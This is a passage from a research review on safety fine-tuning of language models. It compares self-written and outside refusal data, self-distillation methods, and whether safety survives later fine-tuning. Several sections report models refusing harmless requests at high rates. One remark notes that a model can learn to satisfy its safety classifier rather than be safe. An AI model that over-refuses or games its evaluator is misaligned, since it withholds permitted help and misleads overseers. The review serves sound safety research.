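Training on self-written responses produced the lowest harmfulness in six of the seven models and never lowered reasoning scores by more than a point. But neither outside dataset provides a fair safety comparison. SafeChain's teacher wrote its traces without a refusal instruction, and DeepSeek-R1's traces had likewise taught far less safety when it wrote them without one. The models trained on STAR-1 were probably undertrained. In the original STAR-1 experiments, the R1-distilled 7B model gave 93.3% safe responses after training, while here about half of its responses were still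 harmful. *ThinkSafe* trained every model with LoRA, and STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, compared with about 40,000 in the self-written sets.

#### Two models exchange their data

In a better-controlled experiment, *ThinkSafe* swapped the data between model families. Qwen3-1.7B and the R1-distilled 1.5B model answered the same requests under the same refusal instruction, and each then trained on the other's responses.

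The R1-distilled model's average failure rate fell by 14.3 points with Qwen's responses and by 8.0 with its own. In a second exchange, between Qwen3-8B and the R1-distilled 7B model, the R1-distilled model improved by 25.3 points with Qwen's responses and by 14.3 with its own. The less familiar text produced the larger safety gain in both exchanges, perhaps because the Qwen models, which were safer to begin with, wrote better refusals.

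Reasoning, by contrast, fell in every exchange. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on the R1-distilled model's responses, compared with 0.5 after training on its own. This is probably the clearest sign here that familiar data protects reasoning without improving safety.

Training a model on its own responses can still harm its reasoning if they are in a format it would not have used. When the researchers removed the reasoning traces from Qwen3-4B's self-written refusals but left its other responses intact, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning after training instead of 77.2.

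### Putting outside text into the model's words

Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B reword STAR-1 and R1-ACT before training it on them. Rewording the data helped the model keep more of its reasoning ability and hardly changed its average safety. When a reworded trace or answer ran past 5,000 tokens or contained comments about the task, they used the original instead.

The effect was largest for DirectRefusal. Fine-tuning on the original stock refusals cut the model's reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5, but fine-tuning on the rewritten ones cut it only to 48.7. Rewriting also lowered average safety slightly, from 99.5% to 96.3%. For the 32-billion-parameter model in the same series, rewriting raised the reasoning score from 47.0 to 60.1 and lowered safety from 97.0% to 93.9%.

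Rewriting also makes repetitive text more varied, which could account for part of the improvement. It raised reasoning scores by 30.2 points for DirectRefusal and 21.2 for R1-ACT, whose traces are fixed or highly structured, but by only 3.4 for STAR-1, whose traces were already ordinary prose.

The researchers also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. Another model trained on 600 original examples, apparently in the same setup, scored only 16.4%, so single runs are noisy. As evidence that the rewritten data are more familiar to the model, Xie and colleagues show that models trained on them answer mathematics problems more like the starting model does, but this similarity measures how much training changed the model, not how probable the data were beforehand.

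Fine-tuning the model on ten examples from the original STAR-1 raised its average safety from 38.3% to 98.2%, even though the wording was unfamiliar to it. But the model had mostly learned to refuse, and the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered fell from 100% to 30.2%.

One result in the same paper seems to contradict this. With QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, training on the original DirectRefusal data did not improve safety, while training on the rewritten version raised it from 38.3% to 98.7%. But the model had exactly the same scores before and after training on the original data on all three tests, which total 663 requests. Improbable text normally produces large updates, so a training run that failed to take effect seems a likelier explanation than unfamiliar wording.

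### Preference pairs

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest case that a model's own text can improve safety itself. The paper is about preference training, which raises the probability of a chosen response to each request relative to a rejected one. The experiments used six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10,000 requests from a safety dataset.

In one condition, the model being trained wrote several responses to each request, and a reward model picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. In others, the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or a human-approved dataset, and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. A third set of conditions took both the chosen and rejected responses from a pool written by 6 or 11 models.

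Training on entirely self-written pairs led to the lowest attack success rates, followed by the mixed pools. Pairing a stronger model's response with the model's own led to the highest. The effect on other abilities is less clear. When the researchers repeated the comparison with general requests instead of safety ones, the source of the pairs made little difference. All seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.63 on five general tests, and those of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.56 to 0.58. Because this comparison left out safety requests, it provides little evidence about how much safety training harms reasoning.

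Wang and colleagues attribute the safety result to how easily the two responses can be told apart. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model wrote every rejected one, the model can satisfy the training objective by imitating GPT-4o's style, without learning anything about safety. In line with this, the training loss for such pairs fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the chosen from the rejected responses by a wide margin.

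On this account, both responses need to come from the same writer, which does not have to be the model itself. Pairs written entirely by GPT-4o would distinguish the two explanations, because they would be unfamiliar to the model but matched in style. This shortcut cannot arise in supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected response.

### Self-written examples during other training

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) also found in *GR-SAP* that self-written data helped safety. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on five ordinary tasks, such as school mathematics and medical questions, with safety data making up 10% of the training mix. Each model wrote its own safety examples, including the requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after fine-tuning, averaged over the tasks and four safety tests, and the average task accuracy. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety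 datasets.

| Model | Harmful, no safety data | With Aegis | With BeaverTails | With own data | Accuracy, no safety data | With Aegis | With own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 | 59.7 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.4 |

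Self-written data made three of the four models safer than Aegis did, but it was no better at preserving task accuracy, and for Mistral it was worse. This is the reverse of the pattern in the exchange between Qwen3 and the R1-distilled models. Three models were far less safe with BeaverTails than with no safety data. Aegis also came from outside sources and usually helped, so the problem with BeaverTails is probably the quality of its responses rather than their unfamiliarity.

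Familiarity alone does not explain the safety gain either, because the examples that helped most were ones where the model's natural response was unsafe. Fang and colleagues revised the responses that a classifier found unsafe, which made the model safer than dropping them did. They also raised the share of these revised responses to as much as half of the safety examples, although fewer than one in ten of the model's responses had been unsafe.

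### Correcting the model as it writes

Data written by the starting model gradually stop being on-policy during training, because each update moves the trained model further from the starting one. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, avoid this with a method called OPSA. The current model writes a response to the plain request. A frozen copy of the starting model then processes the same request and response, with a safety context placed before the request. At every token, training moves the current model's next-token probabilities toward those of the copy.

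The correction is largest where the two disagree. For Qwen3-0.6B, disagreement peaked in the first 10 tokens of the response and faded after about 30 tokens. It was also high at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here".

Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with SafeChain and their own reproduction of *ThinkSafe*, using the same requests and training all the weights. Their safety score, out of 100, combines three tests of harmfulness and two of needless refusal, and higher scores are better.

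| Model | Safety before | SafeChain | Own fixed responses | OPSA | Reasoning before | SafeChain | Own fixed responses | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 | 71.0 | 82.7 | 88.2 | 51.7 | 39.1 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 | 75.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 | 79.3 | 96.1 | 96.4 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 55.8 | 68.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
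| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 67.0 | 78.9 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

OPSA's largest safety advantages, 8.85 points for the R1-distilled 1.5B model and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B, are over training on fixed responses from the same model. Since both approaches use the model's own text, these gains support OPSA's training method but don't show that self-written text works better than outside text. About 3.4 of the 5.49 points came from refusing fewer harmless requests on one test. OPSA also gives the frozen copy a context that tells it not to refuse harmless requests, and *ThinkSafe* has no equivalent. On average, OPSA improved safety by 4.0 points and reasoning by 3.0. Reinforcement learning, which is also on-policy, had a similar but smaller advantage over STAR-1's fixed text when both used STAR-1's prompts.

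#### Sorting style from safety

A follow-up paper, *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), examined what the model learns from its frozen copy. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the disagreement between the two. Of those tokens, 71% had nothing to do with safety, and many were punctuation or small changes of phrasing. Both were the same model, one with an instruction and one without, so text from a different model presumably contains even more differences unrelated to safety.

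They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on one kind of token at a time. The safety column gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model handled safely, and the reasoning column gives its average score on a mathematics test and a coding test.

| Tokens used for training | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.4 | 62.3 |
| Considering the user's intent or the risk | 89.3 | 62.1 |
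| Words for harm and refusal | 83.9 | 61.9 |
| Turns such as "But" and "Wait" | 78.0 | 62.2 |
| Same top choice, different confidence | 79.3 | 60.5 |
| Other changes of wording | 79.1 | 60.7 |
| Function words and punctuation | 75.6 | 61.0 |

Training on the three kinds related to safety lowered reasoning scores by 0.1 to 0.4 points, while training on the others lowered them by 1.3 to 1.8. This directly supports the idea that learning style is what damages reasoning, although the differences are small and scores on individual tests varied by a point or more between runs. But style and safety can't be fully separated, since training on function words and punctuation alone still raised safety by 21 points.

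The full method trains only on the three kinds related to safety. It also limits how much the model writes during training, because the frozen copy becomes less able to steer a response back to safety after a long unsafe beginning. Liu and colleagues compared it with earlier methods, this time averaging reasoning over four tests:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B safety | Needless refusals | Reasoning | R1-distilled 7B safety | Needless refusals | Reasoning |
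|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 0.2 | 62.8 | 45.2 | 1.4 | 66.7 |
| STAR-1 | 88.3 | 22.8 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 29.2 | 66.3 |
| *ThinkSafe* | 79.5 | 2.6 | 60.3 | 70.4 | 4.2 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 88.7 | 10.6 | 59.9 | 93.4 | 12.6 | 65.7 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 | 6.2 | 61.7 | 96.1 | 14.6 | 66.7 |

STAR-1, the only dataset here from an outside teacher, made both models much safer than their own fixed responses did, partly because it made them refuse more requests of every kind, including about a quarter of harmless ones. On Qwen3-4B, the two kinds of data produced about equal safety, at 92.8% and 93.0%.

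The reasoning scores fit the familiarity idea better. STAR-1 lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score by 5.5 points, but it lowered the score of the R1-distilled model, which was distilled from the same model that wrote STAR-1, by only 0.4. EOPSA lowered reasoning scores the least of the four for both models.

### The teacher flip rate

OPSA needs a safety context that changes the frozen copy's behaviour. To choose one, Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates and measured the teacher flip rate of each. They took harmful requests and had the starting model answer each one twice, with and without the context:

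flip rate = (requests with an unsafe answer without the context and a safe answer with it) / (all requests)

If a model answers 60 of 100 requests unsafely, and the context turns 45 of those answers into safe ones, the flip rate is 45%. Measuring it requires no training, and the safe answers can be worded in any way. The flip rate reflects how much the context raises α, the probability of any safe answer in the earlier proof, while perplexity barely reflects this change.

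The researchers then trained three models with each of three contexts, using 96 harmful requests and varying numbers of harmless ones. The gains below are relative to the starting scores in the OPSA table.

| Model | Context | Flip rate | Safety score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Mild | 11.0% | 64.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Firm | 71.3% | 81.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Strict | 77.5% | 84.4 | 24.6 |
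| Qwen3-1.7B | Mild | 19.0% | 78.6 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Firm | 58.0% | 87.3 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Strict | 66.3% | 88.4 | 18.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | Mild | 9.0% | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | Firm | 35.0% | 70.5 | 14.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | Strict | 54.3% | 73.0 | 17.2 |

Within each model, the three contexts had the same order by flip rate as by gain. Fu and colleagues report this as a perfect rank correlation, but two rankings of three items match by chance one time in six. The comparison between models is more relevant to the STAR-1 puzzle. Over all nine rows, the flip rate and the gain have a rank correlation of about 0.97.

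Some of that correlation comes from headroom. A request can flip only if the model first answers it unsafely, so a model that is already safe has a low flip rate and little to gain. But headroom does not explain all of it. Qwen3-0.6B and the R1-distilled model had similar starting scores (59.8 and 55.8), yet under the strict context Qwen3-0.6B had a much higher flip rate and gained 7 points more.

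A high flip rate can also mean that a context makes the model refuse everything. The paper states that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate, but its own figures contradict this. On one set of harmless requests, Qwen3-0.6B's refusals rose from 0.3% with the mild context to 23.5% with the strict one, and the other two models' refusals also rose. The researchers tested the flip rate only with OPSA, where the context is part of the training, so it may be worse at predicting what a model gains from a fixed dataset like STAR-1.

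### Models with few safe answers of their own

A model can write its own safety data only if it sometimes answers safely. If the probability of a safe response, α, is 0.01, finding one takes 100 samples on average. An instruction to refuse helps only if the model can follow it. In *ThinkSafe*, Llama-Guard rejected 12.9% of the R1-distilled 1.5B model's responses to harmful requests even when the model was instructed to refuse, compared with 0.2% for Qwen3-8B. Training on its own data also helped the smaller model least, reducing its harmfulness only from 67.0% to 55.9%.

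The instruction also changes what the responses contain. *ThinkSafe* tried four wordings of it on Qwen3-0.6B. Two were simple instructions to refuse, and two were instructions to examine the risks or the user's intent first. The second pair produced noticeably less safe models, while reasoning scores stayed about the same for all four. The same model wrote the responses each time, so the difference in safety came from what the responses contained.

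The filter also matters because it decides what counts as safe. *ThinkSafe* used Llama-Guard both to select the training responses and to judge most of the test results, so a model could score well by learning what Llama-Guard accepts. The results were nearly the same when a different classifier, WildGuard, selected the responses, but Llama-Guard still judged harmfulness.

*ThinkSafe* acknowledges that an instruction may bring out little safe behavior in base models that have had no safety training. These models may need safe responses from an outside teacher, or reinforcement learning with a reward for safety, before they can write useful safety data themselves.

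## Perplexity and whether safety survives later fine-tuning

Models often go through more training after safety fine-tuning, for example when a company adapts one to its own documents. This can undo the safety fine-tuning even when the new data are harmless, and a model's safety beforehand is a poor guide to how much will remain. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two methods to make the same 1.7-billion-parameter model safe. The two resulting versions had nearly equal attack success rates, 0.16% and 0.31%. After one pass of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rates rose to 5.16% and 15.47%.

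Familiarity may partly explain whether safety survives later fine-tuning. According to *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), aligned models return quickly to their pretraining distribution when further training pushes against the alignment. If that is right, safe responses that were improbable before safety fine-tuning could be the first to disappear. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang and colleagues compared perplexity with how much safety models lost, which makes their study the most direct test of perplexity on safety data.

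### Why stock refusals might not last

Zhang and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is an "outlier mode" of a model's output. The refusal is much less probable under the base model than a typical response to a harmless request, and it hardly changes from one harmful request to the next. A model should learn such a response quickly and lose it just as easily, because the response has little connection to the rest of what the model does.

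Refusals from released models lack variety. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its responses to 1,000 harmful requests with "I cannot provide information", while its most common opening for ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of responses.

To study learning, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmful requests paired with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a natural response written for each request. Within about 100 steps, the model reproduced both fixed texts almost perfectly, even for harmful requests outside the training data. It never matched the natural responses closely, but the researchers measured word overlap with one particular response, so a model could respond safely in its own words and still score badly. Fixed refusals are therefore easy to fit, but the experiment doesn't measure how quickly the model learned to be safe from the natural responses.

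The gradients from the four-request comparison support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradient for the fixed refusal was eight times as large as the one for the natural responses and differed in direction. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The fixed refusal's gradient had a similarity of 0.30 to the gradient for the unrelated fixed string and −0.05 to the one for the natural responses. For these four requests, then, learning a stock refusal was more like learning an arbitrary string than like learning to respond naturally.

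### Three models after more training

The main experiment used three base models, each trained on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. The safe responses were fixed refusals, the usual responses of the model's instruction-tuned version, or natural responses that explain the harm. Each model then trained on 10,000 harmless instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on AdvBench, averaged over three runs.

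| Model | Safe responses | Perplexity | After safety training | After Alpaca | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 5.43 | 49.3 | 74.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Usual | 2.37 | 46.5 | 63.8 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural | 2.52 | 28.8 | 58.7 | 29.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 30.00 | 23.9 | 86.5 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Usual | 7.39 | 18.3 | 73.2 | 54.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural | 2.78 | 10.5 | 70.1 | 59.6 |
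| Llama-3-8B | Fixed | 38.38 | 41.9 | 79.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Usual | 6.54 | 37.7 | 68.7 | 31.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural | 3.58 | 35.1 | 60.6 | 25.5 |

Natural responses produced the safest version of every model, both before and after the Alpaca training, which is good evidence for using them. The evidence that they help safety last is weaker, because Qwen lost more safety with natural responses than with fixed refusals, and Mistral lost more with natural responses than with usual ones. In those two models, part of the final advantage came from being safer before the Alpaca training.

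Natural responses are also longer, averaging 117 words for Llama, while a stock refusal is usually one sentence. A thousand natural responses therefore give a model far more safety text to learn from. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that raising the share of safety examples in the training mix improved retention even more than immediate safety. Longer responses might have a similar effect.

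### What the perplexity score predicts

The study also included two variants of each kind of response. The "delayed" variant puts a sentence of ordinary model output before the safe response, and the "deep" variant uses an existing method to extend safety training beyond the first few words. This gives nine rows per model. Within each model, the correlation between perplexity and the increase in harmfulness after the Alpaca training was 0.49 to 0.67. Across all the models together, it was only 0.28.

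Zhang and colleagues also report that once perplexity was below 3, lowering it further made little difference. Six of the nine Qwen rows have perplexity below 3, and the increase in their harm scores still varied almost threefold.

To calculate perplexity in this study, the researchers trained the model, collected its responses to harmful requests, and measured how probable those responses were under the original model. A developer could not compute this score before training, and after training could just as easily test the model's safety.

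A more serious problem with the score is that low perplexity can be a sign of failed safety training. If the trained model still complies with harmful requests, its responses may have low perplexity under the original model, but there is little safety left to lose. The nine Llama rows suggest that this happened. Harmfulness here is the average score on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful).

| Safe responses, Llama-3-8B | Perplexity | After safety training | After Alpaca | Increase |
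|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, delayed | 3.21 | 3.54 | 4.14 | 0.60 |
| Natural, deep | 3.21 | 3.43 | 4.05 | 0.62 |
| Natural | 3.58 | 2.35 | 3.34 | 0.99 |
| Fixed, deep | 3.59 | 3.98 | 4.13 | 0.15 |
| Usual, delayed | 4.31 | 3.70 | 4.37 | 0.67 |
| Usual, deep | 4.56 | 3.91 | 4.19 | 0.28 |
| Usual | 6.54 | 2.46 | 3.64 | 1.18 |
| Fixed, delayed | 12.35 | 3.58 | 4.37 | 0.79 |
| Fixed | 38.38 | 2.60 | 4.07 | 1.47 |

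The third and fourth rows have almost the same perplexity but very different results. With natural responses, the model began fairly safe and lost almost a full point. With the deep variant of fixed refusals, it lost only 0.15 because it was already so harmful that it had little safety to lose. The smaller loss therefore doesn't show that the second model retained safety better.

Spearman correlations calculated from the published averages show how much this matters. A negative value means that items ranked high on one measure tend to rank low on the other.

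| Rankings compared | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and harm right after safety training | −0.05 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Perplexity and later increase in harm | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity and final harm | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Harm right after safety training and later increase | −0.83 | −0.20 | −0.80 |

Perplexity had almost no relation to how safe Qwen and Llama were right after safety training. It had some relation to how much safety they lost in later fine-tuning, but their starting harmfulness predicted that loss much better. With nine rows, a rank correlation needs to reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant, and none of the correlations with perplexity does.

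The relation between perplexity and the score increase remains after adjusting for the starting score. If each Llama increase is divided by the distance from the starting score to the worst possible score of 5, its rank correlation with perplexity is 0.59. But no Llama row went above 4.37, and with a more realistic maximum of 4.4 the correlation is 0.38. The ordinary correlation is even more fragile, falling from about 0.69 for the nine Llama averages to 0.32 without the plain fixed refusals, whose perplexity is three times the next highest. So the Llama result mostly reflects the contrast between fixed refusals and everything else.

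### The same preference data with three models

The supervised experiments can't show which model families retain safety best, because the harmful requests came from a different dataset for each model: Do-Not-Answer for Qwen, SorryBench for Mistral and BeaverTails for Llama. A difference between models could therefore come from the datasets. This also makes the pooled correlation of 0.28 hard to interpret.

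Zhang and colleagues used one dataset for the preference training of three models: Alpaca, Vicuna and Mistral's instruction-tuned model. Alpaca-7B had written the responses in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after training on the dataset's original preference pairs.

| Model | After preference training | After further fine-tuning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3 | 86.8 | 20.5 |
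| Vicuna-7B | 7.6 | 48.5 | 41.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1 | 75.4 | 75.3 |

The text should have been most familiar to Alpaca, since it came from the same model, but Alpaca was by far the most harmful at both stages. Its harmfulness also increased the least, again because it had so little safety to lose. Mistral was almost perfectly safe at first but later gave harmful responses to three-quarters of requests. The paper does not report the models' scores before preference training, so we can't tell how much each one gained. Still, the choice of model can affect retention far more than the choice of responses, since replacing the original pairs with natural ones lowered the final figures by only 2 to 4 points.

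A smaller experiment tests perplexity more fairly. Alpaca wrote 50 responses to each request, and the researchers kept the safe ones and chose the preferred response from them in one of four ways. All the candidates came from the same model and had passed the same safety filter, and their perplexity was available before training.

| Choice of preferred response | Harmful after preference training | Harmful after further fine-tuning | Increase |
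|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 14.8% | 58.6% | 43.8 |
| Natural and helpful | 13.3% | 60.8% | 47.5 |
| Random | 11.9% | 61.0% | 49.0 |
| Highest perplexity | 12.9% | 65.8% | 52.9 |

The most familiar (lowest-perplexity) responses gave the best safety after further training, although they had given the worst at first. This is the study's strongest evidence that familiarity helps safety last, because the starting scores were too close to explain much of the final difference. But the effect is modest. Choosing the lowest-perplexity response instead of a random one lowered the final rate by 2.3 points, and avoiding the highest-perplexity response made a larger difference. The effect may also be due to length rather than perplexity, since the researchers did not match the candidate responses for length.

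### Safety after mathematics training

Alpaca's instructions resemble the harmless part of the earlier training, so Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the Llama models on 7,473 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model trained on fixed refusals then refused 16.2% of AdvBench requests, down by about three quarters from 60.6%. The refusal rate of the model trained on natural responses fell by about half, from 67.7% to 34.2%.

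Measured against the original base model, neither fine-tuned model retained any of its safety gain. The base model was graded as refusing 224 of the 520 requests (43.1%) under the same instructions, and both fine-tuned models ended below that. This comparison probably makes them look worse than they were, because the grader also counted a response as a refusal if it failed to provide the requested content, and base models often fail to answer any question properly. Llama-Guard judged 92.5% of the base model's responses unsafe. Natural responses did have an advantage, but the mathematics training still removed much of the safety they had produced.

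The amount of later training also affects the comparison. In a test with 1,000 to 10,000 Alpaca examples, safety declined slowly at first, fell fastest in the middle of the range and then levelled off. Two kinds of safe response could therefore differ greatly after 2,000 examples and very little after 10,000, when both have lost most of their effect.

### Learning from a teacher with safety in its pretraining

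Shang and colleagues compared two methods that differed in who wrote the training text. In one, the student wrote responses and a teacher corrected them token by token, much as in OPSA. In the other, the teacher wrote the text. The teacher had learned from safety-themed text throughout pretraining. The table also includes a student that corrected its own responses with help from a teacher whose safety came only from later training.

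| Training of the 1.7B student | Attack success before GSM8K | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Text by the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Own text, teacher with later safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| Own text, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% |

Training the student on its own text helped it retain safety only when the teacher was safety-pretrained, so the content of the corrections mattered as well as the familiarity of the text. The two methods also measured the difference between teacher and student in opposite directions, which could account for some of the gap between their results. When unsafe examples made up 20% or more of the later training set, the student was no safer than one with ordinary safety training.

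The teacher was more durable than any student. With the same safety training, its attack success rate rose only from 0.16% to 0.80%. This could mean that safe behaviour lasts when long exposure in pretraining has made safety text familiar to the model. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar benefit from marking harmful text with a special tag during pretraining. Attack success was about 8% after later training on GSM8K, much lower than when the tags appeared only in fine-tuning.

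More exposure does not always help. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when the safety-themed text began. With ordinary sampling, models were safest after fine-tuning on GSM8K when this text began about 20% of the way through pretraining, even though models that received it from the start saw more of it. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn general language first to give safety a stable base. They did not measure the probability the models assigned to safe responses, so the later start could have made those responses more probable despite the smaller amount of text.

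### Safety data that resemble the later data

A safe response can be highly probable under a model and still be vulnerable to a particular kind of later training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety was less durable when the safety data resembled the later fine-tuning data.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations together with safe responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each of four later fine-tuning tasks, they ranked the safety examples by similarity to the task's data and trained separate models on the most similar, the least similar or a random selection. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses from models trained with 5,000 safety examples, before and after fine-tuning on each task. The figures before fine-tuning for the similar and dissimilar selections are averages over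 the four tasks.

| Stage | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before later training | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| After Alpaca | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 |
| After dialogue summaries | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 |
| After 100 list-style examples | 74.33 | 72.67 | 71.67 |
| After 100 harmful examples | 67.00 | 66.67 | 69.67 |

The models began almost equally safe, so the comparison avoids the problem of some having little safety to lose. The individual differences are small. The published scores are consistent with a test of 300 requests, which would give the difference between two scores near 40% a standard error of about four points. But the differences mostly point the same way. Across two model sizes and two amounts of safety data, the least similar selection gave better final safety in 15 of the 16 comparisons without an added defence. The exception was the comparison using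 the harmful examples in the table.

Hsiung and colleagues highlight a maximum difference of 10.33 points. It occurs, for example, in the 13-billion-parameter model after training on dialogue summaries, where the rate was 80.33% with the most similar data and 70.00% with the least similar. Part of this difference probably existed before the later training, when models with the most similar data averaged 16.67% and those with the least similar averaged 10.33%.

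Their explanation is that later training data similar to the safety data use the same internal features of the model, so training on them changes more of the weights that produce safe behaviour than training on dissimilar data does. They also found that, with 1,000 safety examples, just five steps of training on harmful data raised the rate of harmful responses from about 21% to over 70%.

Similarity to later data and familiarity to the model are different measurements. Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine between the model's internal representations of safety examples and task examples, taken at the last token of each example. This similarity depends on the data the model is trained on next, whereas the perplexity of a safe response under the starting model does not. A stock refusal can have high perplexity and bear little resemblance to a mathematics solution, while a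 fluent explanation can have low perplexity and look much like an Alpaca answer.

The two measures could therefore favour opposite choices. Natural safe responses are probably more similar to Alpaca's prose than stock refusals are. On Hsiung's account, this should make them easier to erase, but they gave better final safety in all three of Zhang's models. Either familiarity and the other benefits of natural responses outweighed the similarity, or the similarity was lower than it seems. Neither study measured both perplexity and similarity. A researcher could separate their effects by choosing safe responses with high and low perplexity and, within each group, high and low similarity to the later task, while keeping length and safety before the later fine-tuning the same.

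The size of the safety dataset mattered at least as much as its similarity to the later task. With all 7,774 safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses 32.33% of the time after fine-tuning on Alpaca, compared with 39.67% for the best selection of 5,000. Removing safety examples because they resemble a later task could therefore make the model less safe.

Similarity has the opposite effect when safety examples are part of the later training. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 instructions in the form of lists or poems and added 50 safety examples. Only safety examples in the matching style fully preserved the model's safety for both lists and poems. This may be because the later training teaches a model to comply whenever it sees a certain style, and safety examples in that style teach it when to refuse.

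### How new the later data are

The familiarity of the later data matters too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions from two general datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. In one condition they used the datasets' answers, and in the other they used answers the model had generated itself before the fine-tuning. Both conditions used the same kind of training, with five random seeds each.

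Fine-tuning on the model's own answers led to much lower harmfulness scores. One pass over its own answers to Dolly's questions made the model slightly safer, but after more passes it was slightly less safe than at the start. Fraser and colleagues conclude that new content, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning, causes most of the damage. By the 1 − p rule, a model's own answers should also produce small updates, so these models may have stayed safe largely because they changed little.

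Small differences in safety retention were unreliable because results varied with the seed and sampling. After four passes of training on Dolly's original answers, the same model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) links the benefit of model-written data to its having fewer high-perplexity tokens. Models trained on such data lose less of their ability on other tasks. Leaving high-perplexity tokens out when training on ordinary data had a comparable benefit. This kind of perplexity is more useful than the one in Zhang's study for someone adapting a safe model to a new task, because it can be computed before training. However, the results concern general abilities, and safety may not respond in the same way.

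Training a model on its own answers can still make it worse at other tasks. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on their own correct answers to tasks such as general knowledge questions. They then measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including two tests of safety. Performance fell severely when the starting model wrote all the answers in advance. It fell much less when the model wrote new answers before each pass over the data, and hardly at all with reinforcement learning.

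Two differences may explain why Fraser's models fared better. Chen and colleagues kept only correct answers, so training pushed the model to improve at the task, while Fraser's models mostly learned to repeat what they already did. Chen's usual learning rate was five times Fraser's, and lowering it reduced both the losses and the improvement on the task. How far training moves a model may therefore matter more than who wrote the data. In experiments on other tasks, *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task reliably predicted forgetting. Chen and colleagues report that this relationship did not always hold in their experiments.
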